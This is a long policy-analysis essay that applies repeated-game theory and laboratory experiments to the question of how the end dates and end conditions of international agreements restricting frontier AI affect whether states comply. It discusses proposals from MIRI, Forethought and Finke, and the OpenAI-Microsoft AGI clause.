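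Kreps and colleagues show that the number of periods in which anyone breaks the rules has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If the parties also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both, nobody breaks the rules until near the end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula rules out violations while more than 6/p + 3 periods remain, which is 123 periods if p is 5 percent and 603 if p is 1 percent.

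The formula is loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, so cooperation could last much longer than it guarantees. But the guarantee shrinks quickly as the stakes rise. With a temptation payoff of 41 and a payoff of −40 for being exploited, a p of 5 percent rules out violations only while more than 2,443 periods remain, or about 611 years at three months per period.

### Could governments hold such beliefs?

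It seems odd to describe a state as a committed reciprocator, since such a state would keep complying on the last day even if breaking the rules would make it the dominant power. Some governments do follow treaties out of legal habit, and the model requires only a small probability that a state is a committed reciprocator. But the commitment would have to survive changes of leadership, and the leader who signed the agreement may have left office long before it ends.

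A good compliance record doesn't help much either. In the model, a calculating A complies with certainty until late in the game, so B learns nothing about A from its compliance up to that point. Any confidence B has in A must come from other evidence, such as A's domestic law or its conduct under other treaties that were burdensome to honour.

Cooperation doesn't require B to believe that A might be a reciprocator. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which B knows that A is calculating, but A doesn't know that B knows. A plays the reciprocator in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation. The result is the same if A knows that B knows but B is unsure of this. Cooperation can last until near the end as long as it isn't common knowledge that A is calculating. Two governments might well keep up such a pretence for years.

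More naturally, a government may be unsure whether the other fears frontier AI enough to prefer mutual compliance to a secret lead. Kreps and colleagues find that if each party thinks the other might have this preference, there is an equilibrium in which both comply until the last few periods. Both must be uncertain, because if everybody knows that A would always gain by breaking the rules, uncertainty about B's preferences alone can't prevent violation from the start. Even when both are uncertain, each complies only if it expects the other to comply.

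Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, prove that any finitely repeated game with committed types is strategically equivalent to one in which the parties are uncertain about payoffs. This uncertainty must be richer than in Kreps and colleagues' one-sided case, but the result means that a sceptic can't dismiss the reputation argument just because no state plays tit-for-tat mechanically. Whether governments have the right kind of uncertainty remains an open question.

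Different kinds of doubt support different behaviour. Benoît and Krishna assume a small chance that a party is indifferent to all outcomes. This assumption alone can support practically any outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. They introduce the doubt only towards the end of the game, and suggest that "senility" describes it better than irrationality. Cooperation might therefore be possible even if members are quite certain about one another for most of the agreement, as long as they are unsure how the others will act in its final years. But the same doubt can also support much less cooperation, so negotiators can infer little from it about what members will do.

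### Relations that continue after the end

Later dealings between the members can deter a violation in the agreement's last period even if everyone knows the end date, but only if those dealings can turn out in more than one way. Benoît and Krishna call these later dealings the end-game and require them to have several equilibria. One must be a good outcome that follows if every member complied, and for each member there must be another whose harm to that member outweighs its gain from a violation.

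Suppose that after an exclusive arrangement ends, the former members either trade freely in chips and energy equipment or refuse to trade with a violator, who then loses 2 per period. One period of exclusion is enough to offset an extra gain of 2 from a violation in the last period. Offsetting an extra gain of 47 takes 24 periods, or six years if each period lasts three months. The later trading relations can also have a known end date, as long as they last long enough for the losses to offset the gain. They also give members more time to discover a violation, because evidence that emerges a year after the arrangement ends can still trigger the exclusion.

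Excluding a violator must itself be an equilibrium. Any supplier could profit by resuming sales to the violator, so the others would have to shun that supplier as well. If the only stable outcome after the agreement ends is an all-out race, the members have nothing to threaten one another with. A violator would also escape the punishment if its head start let it do without foreign chips.

Benoît and Krishna describe a condition under which members can discipline one another in sequence, so not every member needs to have a lot at stake. If A has two possible futures after the agreement ends, the threat of the worse one can make A reward or punish B shortly before the end. B then has something to lose, and A and B can together discipline C. A country that depends heavily on trade with the other members might play A's part, but it would have to be able to hurt a country that depends less on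 that trade.

Members may also see only imperfect evidence of what the others have done. Hörner and Renault (2023), in *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring*, extend Benoît and Krishna's result to games in which everybody sees the same noisy signals, such as published inspection reports. The extension needs stronger conditions, and they give counterexamples to show that weaker ones would fail. Their theorem doesn't cover secret intelligence, which each member sees and interprets alone.

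If later relations offer too little leverage, members can build up a stake during the agreement. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose letting each party pay a sum to a neutral intermediary in every period. The intermediary returns the total when the game ends, but a party that deviates forfeits its deposits. Each party sees whether the others have paid, and a missed payment triggers the same punishment as a violation. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that paying is then in each party's own interest, so they need to assume only that the intermediary is bound by its commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two or three periods can be enough.

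Spreading the payments out is cheaper than making a single deposit at the start, because money paid later is tied up for less time. As the game gets longer, the total deposited grows in proportion, while its cost in present value stays bounded. Forty payments of 1.2, for example, add up to 48, enough to cover a last-period gain of 47. This works even if the end date is public. It is unclear whether governments would leave that much with an outside body, particularly if violating the agreement would bring lasting military superiority.

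### Leaks and espionage

How much leaking a concealed end can withstand depends on what a member would gain by acting early. Suppose A has learned the date and is now in the second-last period, and let u be the chance that B has not learned it. If A breaks the rules now, it gets T, the temptation payoff, and then P, the payoff from mutual violation. If it waits, it gets R, the payoff from mutual compliance, and then T if B doesn't know the date or P if B does. A waits if

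u ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same as the continuation threshold, except that the probability that B doesn't know replaces the probability of another period. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, A waits if there's at least a 50 percent chance that B doesn't know. Raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 41 raises the required chance to 95 percent.

The risk of a leak also accumulates. If B has a 5 percent chance each year of learning the date, the chance that B knows it after ten years is 40 percent. That is still acceptable at a temptation of 5, but at a temptation of 41 the secret becomes too weak after one year. Salmi suggests that the cooperative result may fail if parties learn each other's dates by waiting, because the final phase of random violations then starts earlier and earlier.

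The calculation changes if the large gain from breaking the rules alone is available only at the end. Suppose the others can take away any lead they discover in time, so that breaking the rules alone is worth 5 in earlier periods but 50 in the last. A then waits until the last period even if there is a 95 percent chance that B knows the date, because A gains so much if B doesn't. Concealment would preserve compliance for years, but it wouldn't stop A from taking the larger gain at the end. If A knows the date and B doesn't, concealment makes this easier, since B will still be complying on the last day.

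If the end date leaks publicly, for example through a newspaper report, every member knows when the agreement ends, and cooperation can unravel in all the remaining periods. If only one member learns the date, compliance may continue, but that member can exploit the rest.

The same applies to spying. Salmi considers a case in which A knows when it will leave and B may have found out the date. Cooperation can continue even if B has almost certainly found out, because B behaves in a way that leaves A some hope that B doesn't know. If A catches B's spy and both governments know it, A loses that hope. Exposing an intelligence operation could therefore harm the agreement more than the operation itself does.

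Members that only suspect surveillance may also change their behavior. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith 2024) models a war in which one side may have secretly gained the ability to observe the other, so the target hedges its communications. A government that feared spying on its withdrawal plans might do the same, which would make its honest messages less useful to the other members. In *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv), players can buy noisy information about how their opponents plan to respond, and this changes which equilibria exist. Such spying threatens Salmi's mixed strategies in particular, because they work only if neither side can predict when the other will break the rules. A member that could read the other's plan would break the rules one period earlier.

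Preparation can reveal a secret end date even if nobody discloses it. In the earlier example, a member that knew the date saved money by preparing only in the last two years. A member that learns a concealed date has the same reason to wait. Its rivals can see when it starts building and may work out why. However, members may not time their preparation this way. Markovich, Banerjee and Seccia, in *The Endgame*, note that when President Obama announced in 2009 that American troops would start leaving Afghanistan in July 2011, the Taliban, who had been expected to wait, responded with a spike in attacks that declined as the date approached. A war has no cooperation to protect, but the case suggests that learning an end date can affect behaviour immediately.

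### More than two members

Most of these models have two parties, but an end date is harder to conceal when an agreement has more members. If each of ten governments has an independent 5 percent chance of learning the date, the chance that none of them learns it is about 60 percent.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who will never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, study large populations in which each player may be committed to defecting whatever the others do. Cooperation fails if the others can't punish a defector without hurting themselves just as badly. Defectors then do better than everyone else on average, and in a large enough group one more defector hardly changes the outcome, so players who have a choice defect too. In one example, players can sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if they can fine those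 who don't contribute, but not if they can only send money to those who do.

In most of the examples so far, the threat is that everybody will break the rules once anyone does, which is the kind of punishment that hurts the whole group. A large exclusive arrangement would need penalties that single out the violator, such as cutting off its chip supply. But the theorem describes what happens as the number of players grows without limit, and few countries could build frontier AI on their own. With three or four such countries, one more violator would change a great deal, so the argument for copying a violator is much weaker.

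### Several possible outcomes

Nearly all these theorems, like the threshold for random ends, show only that cooperation is possible. In the game where one player's number is five too low, two governments with the same information could comply until the second-to-last period or break the rules from the start. Neyman's theorem covers outcomes from full cooperation to constant violation. In Salmi's model, too, a party that expects the other to break the rules in every period has no reason to comply.

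The tit-for-tat model of Kreps and colleagues is the main exception. If B believes that A might be a reciprocator, every equilibrium limits the number of periods with violations, so the parties must cooperate for most of a long enough game. But the prediction depends on that particular belief, which negotiators can't write into a treaty. They can specify what each side should do and how the others will respond to a violation, which may help members settle on the cooperative outcome where one exists, whether or not they know when the agreement will end.

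## Ends triggered by a condition, and what AI proposals specify

Governments might find it easier to accept an agreement that ends when a condition is met, such as AI becoming safe to develop, than one that ends by lottery. But members can see when a condition is close to being met, argue about whether it has been met, and try to influence it.

### End clauses in existing proposals

The MAGIC plan of Hausenloy and colleagues has no expiry date, end condition or exit clause. The consortium would start with provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, then slowly build more capable ones, stopping whenever it couldn't prove they were safe. It would tighten the ban on everyone else by lowering the computing threshold as algorithms improved.

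Finke cites the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the parties can end any treaty by unanimous consent, even one without an exit clause. A single party can leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, within narrow limits. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but thinks a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members probably would.

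Forethought calls its draft treaty an interim arrangement. "Definitive arrangements" would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI has been developed. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues for making the arrangement temporary because the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government, and people could design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help.

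*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty of unlimited duration from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It does not specify what would justify lifting its restrictions, but its suggestions include years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Amendments need consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could keep the restrictions in force.

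Either could also withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it would risk sabotage or military strikes if it tried to develop superintelligence. These terms would remove most of the head start a state could gain by leaving, which none of the other three proposals is designed to do. But it's hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips under the other's supervision, and a state that planned to leave would have good reason to hide some first. The commentary on the draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

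Finke considers a cap on the computing power used in training, rather than a monopoly, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic developments in society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in response to extraordinary events. Finke includes this right only because a non-member might come close to building frontier AI.

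The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could stay ahead of a non-member that had started building. But a departing member could use those four months to build a data centre and start training on its first day outside the agreement.

### The decision after five years

Finke's plan has a fixed end but may be renewed, so members' behaviour shortly before the renewal decision depends on how likely they think renewal is. Suppose a period lasts three months and a renewed agreement would last another 20 periods on average. Members lose 2 for each period of mutual violation instead of mutual compliance, so a violation just before the decision puts 40 at risk if the agreement would otherwise have been renewed.

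With a temptation payoff of 5, the violator gains 2, and a 5 percent chance of renewal is enough to deter it. With a payoff of 41, the violator gains 38, and renewal must be at least 95 percent likely to deter it. Few governments could be that confident about negotiations over conditions nobody has drafted yet.

A member would need much less doubt about the agreement's future to start preparing for a race. In the earlier example, it must spend a total of 16 over two years to build capacity worth 100 on the day the race begins. It would start building at the end of year three if it saw more than a 16 percent chance that the agreement would end after year five. Its rivals might take the construction as a sign that it expected the talks to fail, and start building too.

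A member that wants the agreement to end can also make the talks fail by rejecting every proposed condition. If unanimity seems too unlikely, Finke suggests letting a designated group of members decide. That would make renewal more likely, but members outside the group would have to accept rules they had opposed.

### Finke's criteria

Finke judges possible end conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy means that the condition captures whether members have dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
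- Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition holds, from evidence that all members trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that members keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It also assumes they expect AI to raise economic growth substantially, so keeping restrictions longer than necessary would be costly.

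| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
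| Conditions to be specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

These are qualitative judgements, and at one point Finke rates the precedent for having no end condition as low rather than medium. Only preparedness, which covers safety research and society's resilience to AI, gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke considers how to measure preparedness an open problem, and therefore recommends starting with a fixed term and specifying the conditions later.

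An exclusive arrangement would meet the condition that a global AI project exists. Both Finke and the MIRI draft treat such a project as a possible step out of a broader ban. Finke assumes everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions, so the exclusive arrangement would still need its own end clause.

None of the four criteria covers whether members will comply as the end approaches. Finke does warn that developers may spend the time before a fixed expiry preparing to speed up, and counts this against the accuracy of a time limit. But a preparedness condition could have the same effect if developers can see that it will soon be met.

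### Conditions that members can see coming

Suppose an agreement ends when a panel has confirmed four safety results, one after another, and the panel has a 10 percent chance of confirming the next result each quarter. The agreement lasts ten years on average. A lottery with the same average length would have a continuation probability of 0.975 per quarter, which is above the 0.95 needed for a temptation of 41.

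With the four results, members break the rules from the start. Once the panel has confirmed three, the continuation probability is only 0.9, which is too low to deter a violation. While members wait for the third result, they expect compliance to collapse when it arrives, which again has a 10 percent chance each period, so they break the rules at this stage too. The same reasoning applies to the two earlier stages. At a temptation of 5, the threshold is 0.5 and compliance is stable at all four stages, so visible progress undermines compliance only if a violation is valuable enough.

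The panel could keep its intermediate findings secret. Members would then estimate the chance of an end from the time elapsed, and their estimate would take about 11 years to exceed 5 percent. Strict backward induction would still start at that point, but there is a 64 percent chance that the agreement would already have ended. But secrecy would be hard to maintain, because most safety research is useful only if other researchers can read and check it.

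Progress in safety can also make a violation more attractive just as the agreement's end becomes more likely. As safety methods improve, a secret project becomes less dangerous to the country that runs it, while the commercial and military advantages of being first remain. But members should also become less afraid of what a rival might build, so a state that would break the rules only out of fear has less reason to do so.

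Some conditions contain a countdown. If an agreement ended after three years without a serious AI incident, everyone would know after two quiet years that it could end in exactly one more. Somebody would also have to decide which incidents are serious. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors.

Regular meetings of an expert council can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a violator gains 5, plus another 45 if the agreement ends before the others respond. If the agreement can end in any three-month period, members comply as long as the chance of its ending within a year is below about 53 percent. If it can end only at an annual meeting, the limit falls to about 33 percent, because a violator can act in the last three months before the meeting. A council that could announce its finding at any time would avoid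 this.

### Hastening, blocking and disputing the end

Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet a condition whether or not this makes AI safer. Others may try to keep restrictions in place after they stop being useful. If the condition is an absence of incidents, for example, someone who wants the agreement to continue could cause one. If the condition is a joint project that a particular country has to join, that country can prolong the agreement by staying out.

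Technical tests can also be manipulated, and they can be misleading even if everyone is honest. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with strong incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that ended after the private test would have ended too early, and developers would have an incentive to propose such tests.

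Who must consent to ending the agreement can matter more than how the condition is worded. Suppose that each of five members has a 20 percent chance each year of wanting the agreement to end, independently of the others. If any one member can end it, the chance that it ends that year is 67 percent. If three must agree, the chance is about 6 percent, and if all five must agree, it is about 0.03 percent. In practice, members' wishes would be correlated because they all react to the same advances in AI, so a unanimous decision would be more likely than 0.03 percent.

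Requiring unanimity protects against a rushed end, but a member that can't end the agreement legally may break it instead. Finke thinks this is especially likely if the others can't physically stop it from training models. A right to withdraw gives such a member a legal way out, but makes the agreement less durable for everyone else.

Members may also disagree about whether the condition holds. If A believes that the agreement has ended and B doesn't, A's next large training run will look like a violation to B. B may retaliate even though A acted in good faith, or A may claim good faith to cover a deliberate violation. In the models of earlier sections, everybody knows whether the agreement is still in force. When a condition ends the agreement, that is true only if members accept somebody's ruling as final.

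### Who certifies the finding

Whoever makes that ruling has a good deal of power. Finke notes that governments might disagree with an expert council about how to weigh unemployment against rogue AI, or about how cautious to be, and would see the council's authority as a limit on their sovereignty. Member governments could leave the council less discretion by asking it narrower questions, such as whether anyone has solved a list of specific technical problems. But solving those problems might not make AI safe.

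Certifiers also learn the result before anyone else. A government with a citizen on the panel might hear weeks in advance that the agreement was about to end, which would put it in the same position as a member that had learned a concealed end date. Panel members could work in isolation and publish their decision immediately, but governments could still infer a lot from the evidence the panel requested.

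OpenAI and Microsoft once made part of an exclusive AI deal depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the provision to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is difficult to apply in a contract. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies later agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

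OpenAI's board alone could initially declare AGI, although a declaration would benefit the company by ending Microsoft's rights. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes months of uncertainty over who would decide. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision.

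Six months later, the companies replaced the remaining AGI terms with fixed dates. Under the deal announced by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI said the new terms offered greater predictability. It also gained the right to sell its products through other cloud companies, so the difficulty of defining AGI was probably not the only reason for the change.

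Even so, two companies with close ties and access to courts changed the test for the condition, then changed who would decide whether it had been met, and finally dropped the condition. Rival governments would have more at stake and no court that could compel them to accept a ruling.

### Forethought's clause before and after AGI

Forethought's clause combines a condition, a set period and a backstop. If the committee declared AGI in 2032, members would have until 2037 to make definitive arrangements. If it declared AGI in 2042, the backstop would give them only until 2045. Backward induction can start from the backstop because its date is known, but for most of the agreement's duration the declaration probably matters more.

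If members expect compliance to collapse once the five-year clock starts, they will comply before then only while the declaration seems far enough away. With a temptation of 41 and a detection lag of three months, the chance of a declaration within the next year must stay below about 19 percent for them to comply. Members fund and oversee the project, so they would see its systems improving and could notice when the chance rose above that limit. The United States might notice first, since Forethought's suggested contractors include Anthropic and OpenAI.

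Forethought's definition of AGI is so demanding that the committee could declare AGI long after the most dangerous period. A system that automated nearly all AI research but was still more expensive than people at many manual jobs would not qualify. Once such a system existed, a secret project could be extremely valuable, but the committee would have no AGI to declare and the five-year period would not have started.

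A declaration turns the conditional end into a fixed one, with at most 20 detection lags until the deadline. The danger depends on how fast AI improves afterwards. In Forethought's scenario of a large intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, the joint project soon becomes so superior that it could dominate the world. A member's secret programme would then have little chance of catching up, but taking over the joint project would be worth far more. To guard against a takeover, Forethought's plan would have founding members host the data centres in different countries, give all of them kill switches, and require two thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the models. If progress were slower, five years would give a member time to build a serious rival.

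The draft sets a deadline for new arrangements but has no rule for what happens if members miss it. If the ban on outside training then lapsed, members would know the last day of the monopoly five years in advance. If the ban continued until they agreed on something else, the deadline would only be a target for negotiations, and nobody could count on being free to race afterwards.

Forethought modelled its clause on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States agreed to renegotiate later in return for quick interim agreements on favourable terms. Talks on definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes, initially 60.1 percent,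 at 40 percent, and ended an American company's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

If the United States expected a similar loss of influence from an AI project, it would have reason to delay a declaration of AGI, while its partners would have reason to hasten one. Forethought's draft doesn't specify who appoints the expert committee. The appointment isn't on its list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. A simple majority might therefore be enough, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes.

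The negotiations could also discourage violations. As Benoît and Krishna showed, members can deter violations in the last period if their later relations could turn out either well or badly for each of them. The definitive arrangements could give a violator fewer votes, a smaller share of the profits or no access to the project's models. This threat would be credible against a small member, but much less so against the United States, whose votes could block any change to the treaty. The negotiators could limit members' fear of losing out by agreeing on some terms in advance. For example, Intelsat's interim agreements required the definitive ones to protect members' investments.

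### Relaxing the rules in steps

If a monopoly ends in one step, everything a member could gain from a head start depends on a single day. Finke prefers raising the computing limit in several steps, each with its own condition.

In the earlier example, a violation just before a fixed end is worth 50, with 5 from the usual temptation and 45 from the head start, so deterring it takes a later loss of 47. If members instead relax the limit in ten equal steps, a year apart, and a violation just before any step brings only a tenth of that head start, the violation is worth 9.5, which is 6.5 more than compliance. Before each of the first nine steps, the violator would lose at least 8 from a year of mutual violation, so it has reason to comply. Before the last step, a later loss of 6.5 is enough to deter it, which ordinary trade and diplomacy might well provide.

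This works even if everybody knows the dates of all ten steps, which makes it easier to give governments the predictability they want. But it assumes that a violator gains only a little by getting ahead of each step. A government could ignore the next limit and secretly train a model far above it. The others would still have time to respond, since most of the restrictions would remain in force, but they would need some way to take away the violator's lead.

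The steps may also differ greatly in value. If one of them allowed systems that can automate AI research, it might be worth more than the other nine together, and members would have nearly as much reason to defect before it as before a single end date. According to the MIRI draft, nobody knows how much computing power would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Smaller steps would reduce the chance that any one of them allows the whole jump in capabilities. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, whereas Forethought's threshold is 10^27, a difference that ten doublings would cover.

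Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit on computing power without any decision by the members. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for five years would allow systems that once needed 243 times as much computing power. Doubling the limit every year would in practice relax it about sixfold a year. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason.

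Members could loosen an exclusive arrangement in the same way, by gradually raising the threshold above which only the joint body may train models. Forethought's draft already lets the project adjust its threshold. The joint body could also share more of its older models at each step, so that members would gain less from their own secret work.

A similar idea has gained support from industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Their proposal concerns shared standards among competing companies, so it would neither create nor end a monopoly.

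Relaxing the rules in steps gives members more findings to dispute, but less depends on each one. If a step turns out to be dangerous, they can postpone the next. Reversing a step is harder because by then companies will have built data centres and trained models that were legal at the time. Those data centres would also help a government that later decided to break the remaining rules. The MIRI draft treats this as a risk of leaving any chips in place. With working data centres, a violator could start a forbidden training run almost at once. If members had dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild.

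## Experiments comparing fixed and random ends

In theory, people who know which period of a game is the last should defect from the start, while people whose game ends by lottery can cooperate if another period is likely enough. Economists test both predictions by paying people, usually students, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous partners. Defecting in the game corresponds to breaking the rules of an agreement.

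### Ending a game with a die

The main evidence that random ends help comes from an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2004). In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a probability of one half or three quarters. In the other sessions, everyone knew that a game would last exactly two or four rounds. The random games had the same average lengths, so a difference in first-round behavior shouldn't come from expecting a longer game. Each student played up to ten games of each kind and never met the same partner twice.

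The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated in each of the first four rounds. It leaves out the first three games, when the students were still learning.

| Round | Fixed end after four rounds | Random end, four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |

By the last round of a fixed game, cooperation had fallen to about the level of single-round games. In the fourth round of a random game, it was more than three times as high. Cooperation was also higher in the shorter random games, at 31 and 26 percent in the first two rounds, compared with 13 and 7 percent in the two rounds of the shorter fixed games.

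The gap between fixed and random games widened as the students gained experience. Between the first game and the tenth, cooperation fell from 32 to 21 percent in the fixed four-round games, but rose from 40 to 46 percent in random games of the same average length. Overestimating how long a random game would last doesn't seem to explain the students' cooperation. When Dal Bó asked for estimates in a separate experiment, 93 percent of the answers were at or below the true average.

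Dal Bó also varied the payoffs, which allows a test of the continuation threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). In one version, T, R and P were 100, 65 and 35, so the threshold was 0.54. In the other, they were 100, 75 and 45, so the threshold was 0.45. With an even chance of another round, steady mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second version. Both partners cooperated in 19 percent of rounds in that version, compared with 3 percent in the first.

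But the threshold is a poor guide to how much people will cooperate once the continuation probability exceeds it. A probability of 0.75 is well above both thresholds, yet both partners cooperated in only 21 percent of rounds in one version and 26 percent in the other. A random end roughly doubled the average rate of individual cooperation over the first four rounds, from 21 to 40 percent, but most choices were still defections.

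### A guaranteed minimum length

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant effect on overall cooperation. They paired 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, and each pair played a single long game. Everyone knew that it would last at least 22 periods, but the four groups had different information about what would happen after that:

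- One group knew that the game would end after period 22.
- Another group knew only the minimum length. Its game lasted 28 periods.
- In the two remaining groups, the game had a known chance of continuing after period 22 and after each later period. This chance was 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other.

A treaty could similarly guarantee a minimum term and then end at random. With these payoffs, sustaining cooperation requires at least a 0.31 chance of continuing, so of the two random-end groups, only the one with a 5/6 chance should have been able to do it.

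The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices. The last column follows from the other two.

| What players knew about the end | Periods 1–22 | Periods 1–19 | Periods 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after period 22 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 27 |
| Lasts at least 22 periods | 51.1 | 48.7 | 67 |
| 1/6 chance of continuing after period 22 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 48 |
| 5/6 chance of continuing after period 22 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 55 |

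The random groups cooperated 18 to 20 percentage points more than the group with a known end, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the ending made no difference. Each group had only ten pairs, and their behavior varied widely. In the group with a known end, three pairs made at least 42 cooperative choices out of 44, and three made no more than 3. A single pair switching from one extreme to the other would have moved the group's average by nearly ten points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Dal Bó's result, and its averages differ in the same direction as Dal Bó's.

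The ending did affect the last few periods. Cooperation fell significantly in periods 20 to 22 among players who knew that the game was about to end. It fell less in the two groups with random ends, and that decline could easily be due to chance.

Contrary to the theory, players cooperated almost equally often with a 1/6 and a 5/6 chance of another period, although only the higher chance should have been enough to sustain cooperation. Inexperience may explain this. In a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011) again report no significant effect of the ending on average cooperation, but find more cooperation in longer games. They suggest that people may need to play several games before backward induction influences them much.

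Dal Bó's students had that practice, but governments would enter an exclusive arrangement only once, which makes them more like the pairs at Royal Holloway. If governments behaved like those pairs, a lottery after a guaranteed term might make little difference until the term was nearly over.

The group that knew only the minimum length cooperated more in periods 20 to 22 than before, but its result is the hardest to interpret because nobody knows how much longer its members thought the game would last. Dal Bó makes this objection to every experiment that hides the number of rounds.

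### How fast players can react

In both these experiments, a defector gains for a whole round before the other player can respond. Friedman and Oprea varied the length of this delay in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012). Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played games that lasted exactly 60 seconds, with the time remaining shown on the screen. In some sessions, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices immediately. In others, the game was divided into eight equal steps, and they learned what the other player had done only at the end of each step. In a third set of sessions, only one choice counted.

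After some practice, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 percent with immediate reactions, 25 percent with eight steps and zero with a single choice. Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from two to sixty. Cooperation never developed with two or four steps, but with sixty it was nearly as common as with immediate reactions.

Everybody knew when these games would end, and backward induction works for sixty steps as well as for two. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by comparing two mistakes. Suppose B plans to defect at a moment that A can't predict. A does best by defecting just before B does. If A waits too long, B defects first, and A loses only what is at stake during one reaction lag, however long A had planned to wait. If A defects much too early, it gives up all the cooperation it could have had until B defected. When reactions are fast, cooperating until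 B defects is therefore close to A's best plan, whatever B intends.

They turn this into a prediction by assuming that players ignore small losses and that their planned defection times fall evenly over the last part of the game. Let S be the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects, and τ the reaction lag as a share of the game's length. The median pair should then cooperate for this share of the game:

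1 − √2 · τ(T − S)/(R − P).

With eight steps and payoffs of T = 18, R = 10, P = 4 and S = 0, the formula gives 47 percent. The median rate in the experiment was 50 percent.

For a ten-year agreement with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives 91 percent if the detection lag is three months and 65 percent if it is a year. Faster detection might therefore protect most of a fixed term without a lottery. But this holds only if members ignore the loss from waiting too long. With these payoffs, a member that waits loses 3 compared with defecting one period before the other, which is 2.5 percent of the 120 it could earn over 40 periods of mutual compliance. With a temptation payoff of 41, it loses 39, or about a third of the total, which a government would probably not ignore.

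### Random ends with fast reactions

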